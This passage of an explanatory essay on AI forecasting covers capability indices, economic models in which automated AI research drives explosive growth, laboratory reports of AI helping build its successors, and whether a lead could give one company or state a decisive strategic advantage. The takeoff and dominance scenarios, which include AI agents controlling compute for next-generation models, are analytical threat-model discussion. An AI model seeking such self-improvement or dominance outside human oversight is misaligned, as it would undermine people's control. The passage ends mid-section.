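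In the formula, ρ measures whether a surprise delay in one capability would come with delays in the others. It can't be read off a table of benchmark scores, because the strong correlations between models' scores describe which models do well on which tests. A forecaster might be confident that household robots will trail chatbots by a decade, yet expect that a chip shortage would delay both equally. The two arrival dates would then be far apart but highly correlated.

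The formula also leaves out the possibility that one capability causes the others to arrive, which matters most in the shortest forecasts. *"I was seriously wrong"* (Croxton, November 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI could come as soon as 2027 because AI is speeding up AI research. If automated AI research were one of the ten capabilities, and the others always followed within two years, the expected date for all ten would be 2038 at the latest, even if nothing else linked them.

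Dates published in 2026 differ in roughly the way this arithmetic would suggest. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary on whether the forecast "AGI 2027" can be scored, compares three of them. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects the automated coder in 2028, and the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier. The expert panel says 2050. Kokotajlo's date is for a single capability and the panel's is for AI that can do nearly all office work, so the two are compatible, although the forecasters probably disagree about much else. Benaich's forecast can't be compared with either because it doesn't define AGI. Lee points out that Benaich's report scores its past predictions strictly, counting one with several conditions as correct only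 if every condition holds, but this prediction has no conditions to check.

A single capability can arrive much earlier than forecast, as one did in mathematics. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The solution came 24 years before the date forecast in the 2023 survey, and AI still could not do every office job at that point.

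### Four skills on one set of benchmarks

The forecaster in the ten-capability example chose her own list. A September 2026 version of the Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to derive the list from data instead. It scores each AI model on four abilities rather than one and places people on the same scales.

One number is not enough to compare people with AI models. Most people get nearly everything right on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, whereas many AI models do the opposite. No single ranking can reflect both results. To build a one-number index that included people, the team behind the new version had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy. A forecaster who used that index to date when AI passes people would be ignoring much of the evidence that it hasn't.

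In the four-skill version, each benchmark has a weight for each skill. The expected score follows the same S-shaped curve as in the original index, but it depends on a weighted sum of the abilities and starts from the score that guessing would give:

score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

The four θs are the abilities of the model or person, the four a's are the benchmark's weights on those abilities, d is its difficulty, and g is the score from guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options. A hypothetical benchmark might have a weight of 1 on puzzles, 0.5 on science, a difficulty of 1 and a guessing score of 0. A model with an ability of 1 at puzzles and 0 at science would score 50% on it, as would a model with 0 at puzzles and 2 at science.

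The formula assumes that a strong skill can make up for a weak one, which is not true of many real jobs. The team also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge. A compromise between the two versions converged only under heavy constraints, and it made worse predictions.

The team fitted the abilities, weights and difficulties together for AI models and nine groups of people, from the average person to committees of experts. They then named each skill after the benchmarks that depend on it most, and extended the recent trend of the best models to estimate when AI would pass each group.

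| Skill | Best models, September 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every group of people | Already passed |
| Agentic work (long jobs on a computer) | About level with skilled generalists | Above committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person | Above domain experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 |

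The remaining skill, answering older sets of questions, has no forecast, because developers stopped running those tests on their best models in about 2024.

The date when AI passes domain experts therefore depends on which skill is measured. Models passed experts on scientific knowledge by 2023, though this probably reflects the design of the tests more than the models' ability in science. The tests reward recall across a whole field, which is easy for a model trained on text from across that field. On one chemistry test, experts average 43% and the best model scores 81%. For puzzles, the date is spring 2027, so the date for all three skills together is spring 2027 or later.

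All of these dates are shaky because the team had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks, or about six scores for each test-taker. Many combinations of abilities and weights fit so little data equally well, and repeated runs of the program found different sets of skills. The runs agreed only after the team required experts to be at least as good as generalists at every skill and made the program favor solutions in which each new release in a model family improves on the last. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they mean that some of the steady progress a forecaster sees in the results was built in.

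Even then, four of the ten runs found another solution that fits the scores as well as the majority's. It places people lower on agentic work, so the best models are about to pass every human group. It also places people higher on puzzles, so the best models are still below the average person. The same evidence and the same four skills can thus support opposite answers about whether AI has passed ordinary people at puzzles. More tests of people would help more than a more sophisticated method, especially for agentic work, where the human scores rest on a handful of measurements.

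### Scoring the units against later releases

When the team hid individual scores and predicted them from the rest, the four-skill version beat a one-number index by about thirty times the stated uncertainty. Some of that advantage probably comes from including people, whose strengths are very different from the models'. Among AI models alone, Zhu's three factors did only slightly better than a plain average.

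Hiding scores at random is also too easy a test of forecasting. If someone hides a 2026 model's score on a coding benchmark, they can still estimate it from the model's other 2026 scores, which a forecaster in 2025 didn't have. The team has proposed a harder test, which is to fit the index to an old snapshot of the data and check its forecasts against models released later.

Researchers could test these methods by fitting a single index, a four-skill index and a separate trend line for each benchmark, using only scores published by September 2025. Each method would predict the best models' scores on each benchmark over the following year, with an uncertainty range. The researchers would then compare the predictions with the actual scores and penalise both wrong predictions and ranges that were too narrow. They would need to repeat this from several starting dates, because a surprise such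 as the arrival of reasoning models could make any method look good or bad in one year. If the single index predicted best, the extra skills would be adding more noise than information. If separate trend lines predicted best, forecasters would do better to forecast a date for each capability from its own evidence.

No such contest between units has a published result, but a survey of human forecasters gives a partial preview. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict five benchmark records for the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with what happened:

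| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |

These errors are the kind of evidence needed to estimate ρ, the correlation between surprises in the ten-capability formula. Two forecasts were almost exact, two were much too low, and one was too high. If the five benchmarks had moved together, a better year than expected should have raised every result above its forecast. A good deal of the surprise therefore seems to have been specific to each capability. But SWE-bench Verified was already nearing its maximum, and one year of results cannot show how much of the surprise is shared.

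Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a more consistent pattern over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. When nearly everyone errs in the same direction, the errors probably have a shared cause, which suggests a fairly high ρ. This is also a reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late, though Todd scored near-term forecasts and nobody can yet score forecasts for 2050.

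Half of the 421 forecasters expected machines that could do every task by 2030, the event that the researchers in 2023 had dated to 2047. This half predicted faster progress on the benchmarks than the rest did, but the two halves were about equally accurate, so accuracy on benchmarks did not show who was right about full automation. Epoch AI explains that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree by decades about when AI will do all work. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, differ mainly over how much one can infer about the rest of the work from a benchmark score.

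The same forecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Forecasters who count paid work would need their own version of this test. They could draw up a fixed list of tasks, predict which ones firms will hand over to AI within two years and at what cost, and then check the predictions.

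## Is automating part of the work enough for a fast takeoff?

AI research differs from other paid tasks because, if AI takes over part of it, the next models arrive sooner and can take over more work of every kind, including more of the research. AI companies call this *recursive self-improvement*. A takeoff could then begin while people still do most of the world's work. But the research left to people might slow down the rest, as a slow task limits output in the weak-link models.

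Two economic models from 2026 include both effects and give very different dates. Jones and Tonetti treat all research as one activity, and in their main case growth speeds up only slightly over the next fifty years. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, divide research into software, chips and everything else, and in their simulation growth explodes within six years. (This is the Tom Davidson whose 2023 model let a single level of effective compute decide which tasks AI could do.)

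### One stock of ideas

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research and that all research adds to a single stock of ideas, Q. The stock grows each year at a rate proportional to

research spending / Q³

so once the stock has doubled, growth at the same pace costs eight times as much. New ideas improve machines a great deal and people only a little. When machines become good enough at a task, firms switch to them, output rises, and research spending rises with it. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. They slow it with weak links, using an elasticity of substitution of 0.3.

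Jones and Tonetti project growth under two assumptions, each drawn from history, about how strongly ideas improve machines. If the whole economy behaves like American business since 1950, where machines improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If every industry instead behaves like the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040, and becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

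"Infinite" here means that income doubles an unlimited number of times in a finite period. If income doubled in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, all the doublings would fit into four years. Economists call the end of that period a *singularity*. A real economy would reach physical limits first, so the date of a singularity is best taken as the time by which growth has become unrecognisably fast.

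Even in the fast case, growth explodes only if firms can eventually automate every essential task. If 3% of tasks must always stay with people, growth speeds up for a while and then falls back towards the slow rate at which people improve. In the slow case, the paths with permanent human tasks and with full automation are indistinguishable for 75 years, so a forecaster could not tell from growth statistics which one the world was on until about the end of the century.

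These numbers have changed between versions, and Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary. The figures above come from the March version. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026) summarises a February talk in which explosive growth came after a 75-year delay. In slides from May, Jones raised the slow case from 2.5% to 2.6%. He raised the fast case much more, with growth in 2040 rising from nearly 10% to 13% and income per person in 2050 rising from 7.4 to 23.5 times its old trend. The elasticity may have changed too. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), summarising Jones's summer article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, reports that automating all cognitive work, half of the economy's inputs, would raise output by 19%. The weak-link formula gives that result with an elasticity of 0.2, not 0.3.

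In the March paper, Jones and Tonetti write that income per person in the slow case would be 13% above its old trend in 2060, which looks like a slip. If growth climbs from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, income would be at most about 7% above that trend in 2060 and would reach 13% only around 2075.

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the loop in a single number, Φ. Below 1, growth eventually settles at a steady rate, and above 1 it explodes. They show that it is roughly

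Φ ≈ (rate at which people improve + x / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

where σ is the elasticity and x is the share of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. In the slow case x is 1.7%, people improve by 0.5% a year and output grows by 3%, so Φ is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7) / 3, or about 1. Their more exact figure is 0.95. In the computer case x is 4% and Φ is about 2.

The slow case is therefore very close to the threshold. If the elasticity were 0.5 and the other inputs were unchanged, Φ would be 1.3. Studies of labour and capital do not rule out that elasticity. Distance from the threshold is also a poor guide to dates, since the computer case is at twice the threshold and still needs about forty years.

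### Software, chips and everything else

Davidson and colleagues give each kind of research its own difficulty, β. Each time a technology doubles in quality, researchers need 2^β times as much effort to keep improving it at the same pace. β is about 1 for software, so the effort must double. It is about 0.2 for chips, so the effort must grow by only 15%, and about 3.1 for the rest of the economy's research, so the effort must grow more than eightfold.

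Jones and Tonetti's single stock has a difficulty of 3, almost the same as the figure for the rest of the economy, but they offset this by assuming that ideas improve machines strongly. With both steps included, keeping up the pace after machines have doubled in productivity takes 65% more research in the slow case and 23% more in the computer case. Their computer case therefore resembles a world in which nearly every machine is as easy to improve as a chip. They expect the truth to be a mix of their two cases, but a single stock cannot represent a mix because it makes cranes and computers improve at the same rate.

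Davidson and colleagues give a condition for growth to explode:

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of work that AI does in one of four areas: producing goods (Y), software research (S), chip or hardware research (H) and all other research (A). The labour share of income, 1 − α, is taken as 0.6 here.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose the effective compute available to run AI rises by 1% while the number of people stays the same.

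- In production, AI does a share fY of the work, so output eventually rises by fY%, and companies can afford that many more chips.
- Software research gets fS% more effort. Because ideas become harder to find, software ends up fS/βS% better, and better software means more effective compute.
- Chip research works in the same way and adds fH/βH%.
- Other research makes the whole economy more productive. Firms also invest some of the extra income in ordinary machinery, which enlarges the gain, so output and the chip budget rise by fA/((1 − α)βA)%.

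The sum is the further rise in effective compute that results from the initial 1% rise. If it is more than 1%, each round is larger than the one before.

With the values above, the four weights are 1 for production, 1 for software research, 5 for chip research and 0.54 for other research.

| What AI automates | Sum |
|---|---|
| 5% of everything | 0.38 |
| 13.3% of everything | 1.00 |
| 20% of chip research, nothing else | 1.00 |
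| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 |
| All other research, nothing else | 0.54 |
| 60% of software research and 10% of chip research | 1.10 |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1.33 |

Automating more than 13.3% of the work in every sector is enough for a fast takeoff, and so is automating more than 20% of chip research alone. Chip research has such a large effect because chips have been unusually easy to keep improving.

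With a β of 1, software research cannot produce accelerating growth on its own, even when AI does all of it. Doubling the quality of software doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, but it also doubles the effort the next improvement takes. The two effects cancel, so software improves at a constant pace. If other sectors add chips or make them better, the number of AI researchers grows faster than the effort each improvement takes, and software progress speeds up. Very little progress in those sectors is enough to turn steady growth into accelerating growth.

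Dividing AI into separate capabilities can thus bring a takeoff forward. In the example of ten capabilities, an event that needed all ten had to wait for the slowest. Under this condition the sectors' contributions are added together, so a weak sector contributes less but does not block a takeoff. An AI that did 60% of software research and 10% of chip research would meet the condition, although neither contribution (0.6 and 0.5) would be enough alone, and the AI might still be useless for growing food or nursing patients.

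Davidson and colleagues fit their main simulation to recent trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. AI does not yet do all software research, so those six years have not started.

The simulation has some room for error. The sectors that are 5% automated contribute 0.33 to the sum, so software has to contribute at least 0.67 for the total to reach 1, and it does if βS is below about 1.5. If software ideas get harder to find faster than that, the condition fails even with all software research automated. Researchers have far less data on the difficulty of AI software research than on chips, where the record goes back half a century. But the figure for chips comes from decades in which manufacturers kept shrinking transistors, a method that is nearing its limits, so it may not hold in future.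 If βH were 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold for automating every sector equally would rise from 13% to 28%, though the sum in the main simulation would still be above 1, at 1.13.

### How fast automation has to go

The condition treats every f as fixed. That is right when the elasticity of substitution is one, but with weak links (an elasticity below one), extra compute adds less and less as AI speeds up its tasks. Suppose AI does half the tasks in a research field and people do the other half, with an elasticity of 0.5. At first, 1% more compute raises research output by 0.5%. If compute then grows a hundredfold while AI still does the same half, the AI's tasks get done almost instantly but the human tasks take as long as before, so 1% more compute raises output by only 0.01%. In effect, f has fallen from 50% to 1%.

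Automation can keep up with compute growth if AI takes over more tasks. To hold f at 50% while compute grows a hundredfold, AI's share of the tasks has to rise from 50% to 91%, or to 96% with an elasticity of 0.3. As a rule of thumb, once people do only a small part of the work, their share of the tasks must shrink by about (1 − σ)% for every 1% that compute grows. The term x / (1 − σ) in Jones and Tonetti's Φ expresses the same relationship.

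Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough, but this is a demanding condition. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses have automated about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950. At that rate, the human share of tasks would take about 85 years to fall from 50% to 9%. At the computer industry's rate, it would take about 43 years. If the effective compute available for research grew 24-fold a year, the rate estimated earlier for the largest training runs, meeting the condition would require the same fall in a year and a half.

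Most of the gap between six years and several decades comes from different assumptions about automation. Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks are automated when machines become cheap enough, at speeds taken from the past. Davidson and colleagues start from a world in which AI already does all software research and ask what follows. Both could be right about their own question. If language models could take over half of the remaining office tasks in five years, the automation rate x for those tasks would be about 14% a year, and Jones and Tonetti's equations would produce an early explosion.

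In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu counted slow automation among the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth, since a large total gain spread over a long period need not look explosive. They also showed that the harder it is to replace one task with another, the later the gains come. They still thought slow automation was unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because that would require a large gap in compute and data between AI that starts to speed up growth and AI that can do everything. The same gap sets the length of takeoff in Davidson's 2023 model.

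### Criticism of the single stock

Dominic Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds Jones and Tonetti's account of the past very reasonable but doubts that their simulation will change the mind of anyone who expects AI to transform the economy soon. He wrote about an earlier version, but his main points also apply to the March version. The simulation has a single stock of ideas, so it treats a better way of training neural networks and a better way of milking cows as the same kind of thing and cannot show AI improving AI. He suggests using several stocks, as Davidson and colleagues do.

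Coey also objects that new ideas in the model help all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would aim their research at whatever is holding them back. The weak-link formula shows how much that could matter. In the earlier example, where one task produces 100 units and the other 10, a further tenfold improvement in the strong task raises the total only from 9.1 to 9.9, while doubling the weak one raises it to 16.7. Companies therefore have a very large incentive to work on their weakest tasks, though some of those stay weak because they are hard to improve.

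Two more of his suggestions concern quantities that Jones and Tonetti hold fixed. They base the difficulty of research on the past, but AI might make it easier to find and combine earlier work. Φ in the slow case is so close to 1 that a small change would push it above 1. If the 3 in the research equation were 2.8, Φ would rise to about 1.02. He also thinks that a programming agent is more like an extra worker than a better tool, and that companies can add such workers as fast as they can pay for them, whereas the human workforce in the model grows by 1% a year.

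Jones and Tonetti could answer that their model already includes digital workers, as machines that can do tasks people used to do. If AI could do most tasks, the share of tasks automated in the model would rise rapidly. This seems right, so the disagreement is again about how fast the share will rise. Coey admits that it is much easier to suggest extensions than to build a model that includes them.

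The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak in 2026, attributes nearly all of the disagreement to robots. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest case, because he thinks robots will match a typical person at general physical work around 2030. After that, the remaining weak links would be things like energy supplies instead of human labour. The elasticity would then matter little, since it holds growth down only while some essential task improves as slowly as people do. He also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from language models.

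His argument depends on progress at mental work carrying over to physical work, and the evidence for that is thin because the physical-AI benchmarks don't use working robots. If robots arrive ten years late, the growth he forecasts will be late too, whatever happens to software.

### Work that growth can do without

In Jones and Tonetti's formula, every task is essential, even playing professional sport, which they think may resist automation. But a shortage of professional athletes might not limit steel production or chip design.

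The economist Pascual Restrepo asks this question about each task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives his definition. Work is a *bottleneck* if output can grow without limit only when either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it also grows without limit. Generating electricity is probably a bottleneck. Other work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows without limit. For example, if everyone still went to human barbers and the number of haircuts never rose, haircuts would become a smaller and smaller share of a growing economy.

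In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, and output then grows with the supply of computing power. Wages end up equal to the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. People may still do plenty of other work, but that work no longer limits growth. A forecaster who accepts this would ask which of the tasks AI can't yet do are bottlenecks, rather than what share of tasks it can do.

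Asking that question would remove barbers and footballers from the list of obstacles to a takeoff, but not the people who install transformers at power stations. Physical work is the obvious candidate for a lasting bottleneck, and Bara includes it in the model. He relies on *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that arithmetic and logic are easy for computers while walking and handling objects are hard, the opposite of what people find. If some essential physical task stays impossible to automate, people keep a permanent share of income, which is half in his example.

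Bara's example shows that a gap in difficulty between mental and physical work becomes a delay between automating them, but it doesn't show how long the delay would be. In the example, AI takes over mental work after about 11.5 years and physical work after 92. Bara starts from an estimate that the world's AI chips can do 10²² calculations a second, but then uses 10²² a year, which is about thirty million times less. With only that corrected, computers could do the mental work at once and the physical work in about six years. He also assumes a workforce of only half a million people, and a realistic one would make the dates later again.

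The bottleneck question is narrower for a takeoff driven by AI research, because it concerns only the loop in Davidson and colleagues' condition. That loop needs better software, better chips and more chips. Much of the software work happens on computers, but making chips takes factories, machine tools, power stations and the people who build them. The condition leaves out delays, such as the years needed to build a new chip factory, so it shows whether growth would accelerate but not how long each turn of the loop takes.

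Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Davidson used in 2023, separates AI research from AI production (the chips, factories and power that AI depends on) in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defines three milestones for an industry by imagining that its people suddenly stop working. The industry has reached *adequacy* if machines could keep it going at all, however badly, *parity* if losing the people would hurt it less than losing the AI, and *supremacy* if output would rise without the people. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. She expects AI production to follow once the new systems have learned to run robots, mines and factories. No industry has reached adequacy yet, and in farming, for example, the tractors would stand still if the farmers stopped working.

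### What the laboratories report

Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy but has not reached it. If AI agents replaced every researcher, she expects the agents would get stuck and progress would halt within weeks.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

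Work described as "automated" can involve very different amounts of human input. 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that AI made 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes as of September. But only 11.9% of the requests to merge new code were fully autonomous, meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote central parts. Anthropic and OpenAI reported that AI wrote 80% to 90% of their code.

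These two percentages give very different results when used as the automated share of software research in Davidson and colleagues' condition. At 91%, AI would have to do only a little over 1% of the work in every other sector to meet the condition. At 12%, it would have to do more than 13%. Neither figure is quite the share that the condition requires. Software research includes choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results, as well as writing code. The 11.9% also leaves out the help that AI gives with the rest of the changes.

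A simple calculation suggests why progress could stay steady even with so much automated code. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 64% as long as before, so research goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, research would go slightly less than 1.7 times as fast. If training runs take months no matter who writes the program, as 虎嗅网's article points out, the remaining 60% limits how much research can speed up.

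A steady index is also compatible with AI helping a great deal. If ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort each year to keep its pace. Jones raises this possibility for the whole economy, where electricity, engines and computers may have kept growth at 2% when it would otherwise have slowed. DeepMind's AI could be doing the same for its index. But this explanation would fit almost any result short of a collapse, so it needs support from figures on how much human effort and compute went into each year's gains.

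The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident a few weeks later. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports an interview published in the *Financial Times* on 29 November, in which Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. AI systems help design the networks, tune their settings, generate training data and find faults. He said people would keep oversight and did not claim that the loop runs by itself. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents control part of the computing resources used to develop the next Gemini models.

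The two accounts don't quite contradict each other. The October report's figures on code ended in September, and the four Gemini 4 models came out between 13 October and 18 November, so AI's contribution may have grown in between. But the quick release of four models is weak evidence of faster research, because they differ in how they trade speed against depth and could share most of their development. The October report also relied on measurements, while the interview gave a chief executive's judgement of his own products.

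Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar claim about the whole industry. cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) reports that he said in September that progress had clearly accelerated since the summer, partly because AI increasingly takes part in developing its successors. In November he proposed that the US Congress make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next one. Each round of AI-assisted development would then take at least that long. Some critics suspect that the large companies want regulation that smaller rivals could not afford. That suspicion does not show that Amodei's claim is false, but it is a reason to ask for numbers that support it.

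Claude Fable 5.2 arrived early on the Epoch index, which is some outside evidence of a faster pace, but more computing power could explain it, as DeepMind said of Argon.

The laboratories could learn much more from an experiment. A company could give two research teams the same computing budget and the same goal, such as reducing the compute needed to train a model to a fixed score, and let only one team use AI agents. If that team reached the goal in half the time, AI would be doubling the pace of that research. Repeating the comparison with each new generation of models would show whether the advantage was growing and how quickly. Jones and Tonetti take this growth rate from past data, while Davidson and colleagues have to assume it.

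## Does a lead in one capability become a lead in all?

A company whose AI speeds up its research should improve that AI faster than rivals whose AI helps them less. Some forecasters conclude that a small lead will grow until one company or state is ahead in everything, including weapons, science and business. Others expect leads in AI to last only months, or to differ so much between fields that nobody can dominate the rest.

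### A lead measured against the length of takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other strengths that would let a project dominate the world. He thought whether a project gained one would depend largely on how its lead compared with the length of the takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. If takeoff lasted days or weeks, the front-runner would probably finish before the next project started. If it lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

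If two companies follow the same path three months apart, and effective compute grows 24-fold a year, the rate estimated earlier for the largest training runs, the leader has about 2.2 times as much as the follower. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, the leader would have about 2,800 times as much. But the follower would still be only three months behind, and would then have everything the leader has now. The lead is therefore decisive only if the leader can use it to stop the follower within those three months.

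Followers can also shorten the lag by hiring the leader's staff, reading its publications or training their own models on the output of the leader's models. A leader can lengthen it by keeping its methods secret or spending its extra revenue on more chips.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply this reasoning to states. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of development would fit into one year. They think the state that got there first might stay ahead for years, or indefinitely. It could gain "subnuclear dominance", the ability to subdue its enemies without upsetting nuclear deterrence, or a "strategic monopoly", which would leave its rivals at its mercy.

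The step from research to war depends on superintelligence being general enough to speed up every kind of military invention. But the weapons Hendrycks and colleagues list are much narrower. One would find submarines, exposing the missiles they carry. Others would locate mobile missile launchers, shoot down incoming missiles or destroy a country's infrastructure through hacking. A state could conceivably build one of these while trailing in most other uses of AI, so this part of their argument does not need a general lead.

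Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals would let anyone get so far. They expect a state that saw its rival nearing a monopoly to hack the rival's project or bomb its data centres, a threat they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*. Satellites could see a huge secret project in the desert. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also treats deterrence as promising, but explains why it might fail. Sabotage would probably delay progress instead of ending it, and it could start a war. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

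### Spreading a technology and inventing it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that spreading a technology matters more to a country's power than inventing it. In a 2024 article, *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*, and a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he proposes that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, which takes decades and many people with the right skills. The usual explanation is that countries rise by dominating the fastest-growing new industries and keeping the profits. Ding compared the two explanations in three industrial revolutions.

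| Period and leading economy | Industries that attracted attention | What the leading economy spread | Skills that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First industrial revolution, Britain | Cotton textiles | Iron machinery and mechanisation | Practical mechanics and machine-makers |
| Second, United States | Chemicals and electrical goods, in which Germany was strong | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | Mechanical engineers |
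| Third, United States | Chips and consumer electronics, in which Japan was strong | Computers | Software engineers and computer scientists |

In the ChinaTalk interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding attributes Britain's lead over France and the Netherlands to iron machine-making, which spread gradually through the rest of the economy. He says cotton attracts historians because it grew so quickly.

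Japan is the most useful case for AI because it seemed to be winning in the 1980s. American policymakers feared that its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the leading economic power, according to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book. But the United States put computers to use more widely. Ding attributes this to America's much broader base of software engineers and computer scientists, according to another review, the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*.

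Ding told The Wire China that politicians fixate on the wrong things in the AI race, and that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. He therefore expects AI to give the United States an advantage. He would expect this even if a Chinese company had the best model.

Ding relies on only three cases, and Japan's may have other explanations, including the financial crash of the early 1990s and a shrinking workforce. A bigger problem is that Ding's mechanism depends on skilled people. American firms needed programmers to put computers to use, but AI can now write much of the software itself, so a country with few engineers might catch up by renting AI to do their work. Ding's supporters can reply that someone still has to work out what a hospital or factory needs. Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees supports them for now.

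Ding and Bostrom could both be right, because they were writing about different timescales. A one-year takeoff would end before schools had trained a new generation of engineers, while a thirty-year takeoff would leave plenty of time for a country that didn't invent the technology to overtake the one that did.

### Several races with different leaders

The United States and China lead in different parts of AI, though people often describe their competition as a single race. The United States has a large lead in chips. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. American companies also make the strongest models that people can use through a paid service. Chinese companies lead in *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The International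 Federation of Robotics reported that China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, though the number of robots is weak evidence of the quality of the AI that controls them.

The leading companies also have different strengths. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the record Claude Fable 5.2 had just set.

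These near ties conceal larger differences in particular subjects. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split the index by subject:

| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but its overall lead over Fable 5.1 equaled about seven weeks of progress at the trend rate of 14 points a year. Epoch AI revises its estimates as new results arrive, and by October it had raised Fable 5.1 from 164 to 166, a change as large as the gap between the two models.

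OpenAI's weakness in software persisted in its next model. The research firm SemiAnalysis tests models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judges it bad at software engineering. OpenAI's lead in mathematics does not seem to have produced a lead in programming, although computers can check the answers in both. This resembles "Claudiness", the pattern in which Anthropic's models were strongest at long computer tasks.

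Models differ even more in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis looks at the questions a model fails to answer correctly and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know:

rate of wrong guessing = wrong answers / (wrong answers + admissions of not knowing)

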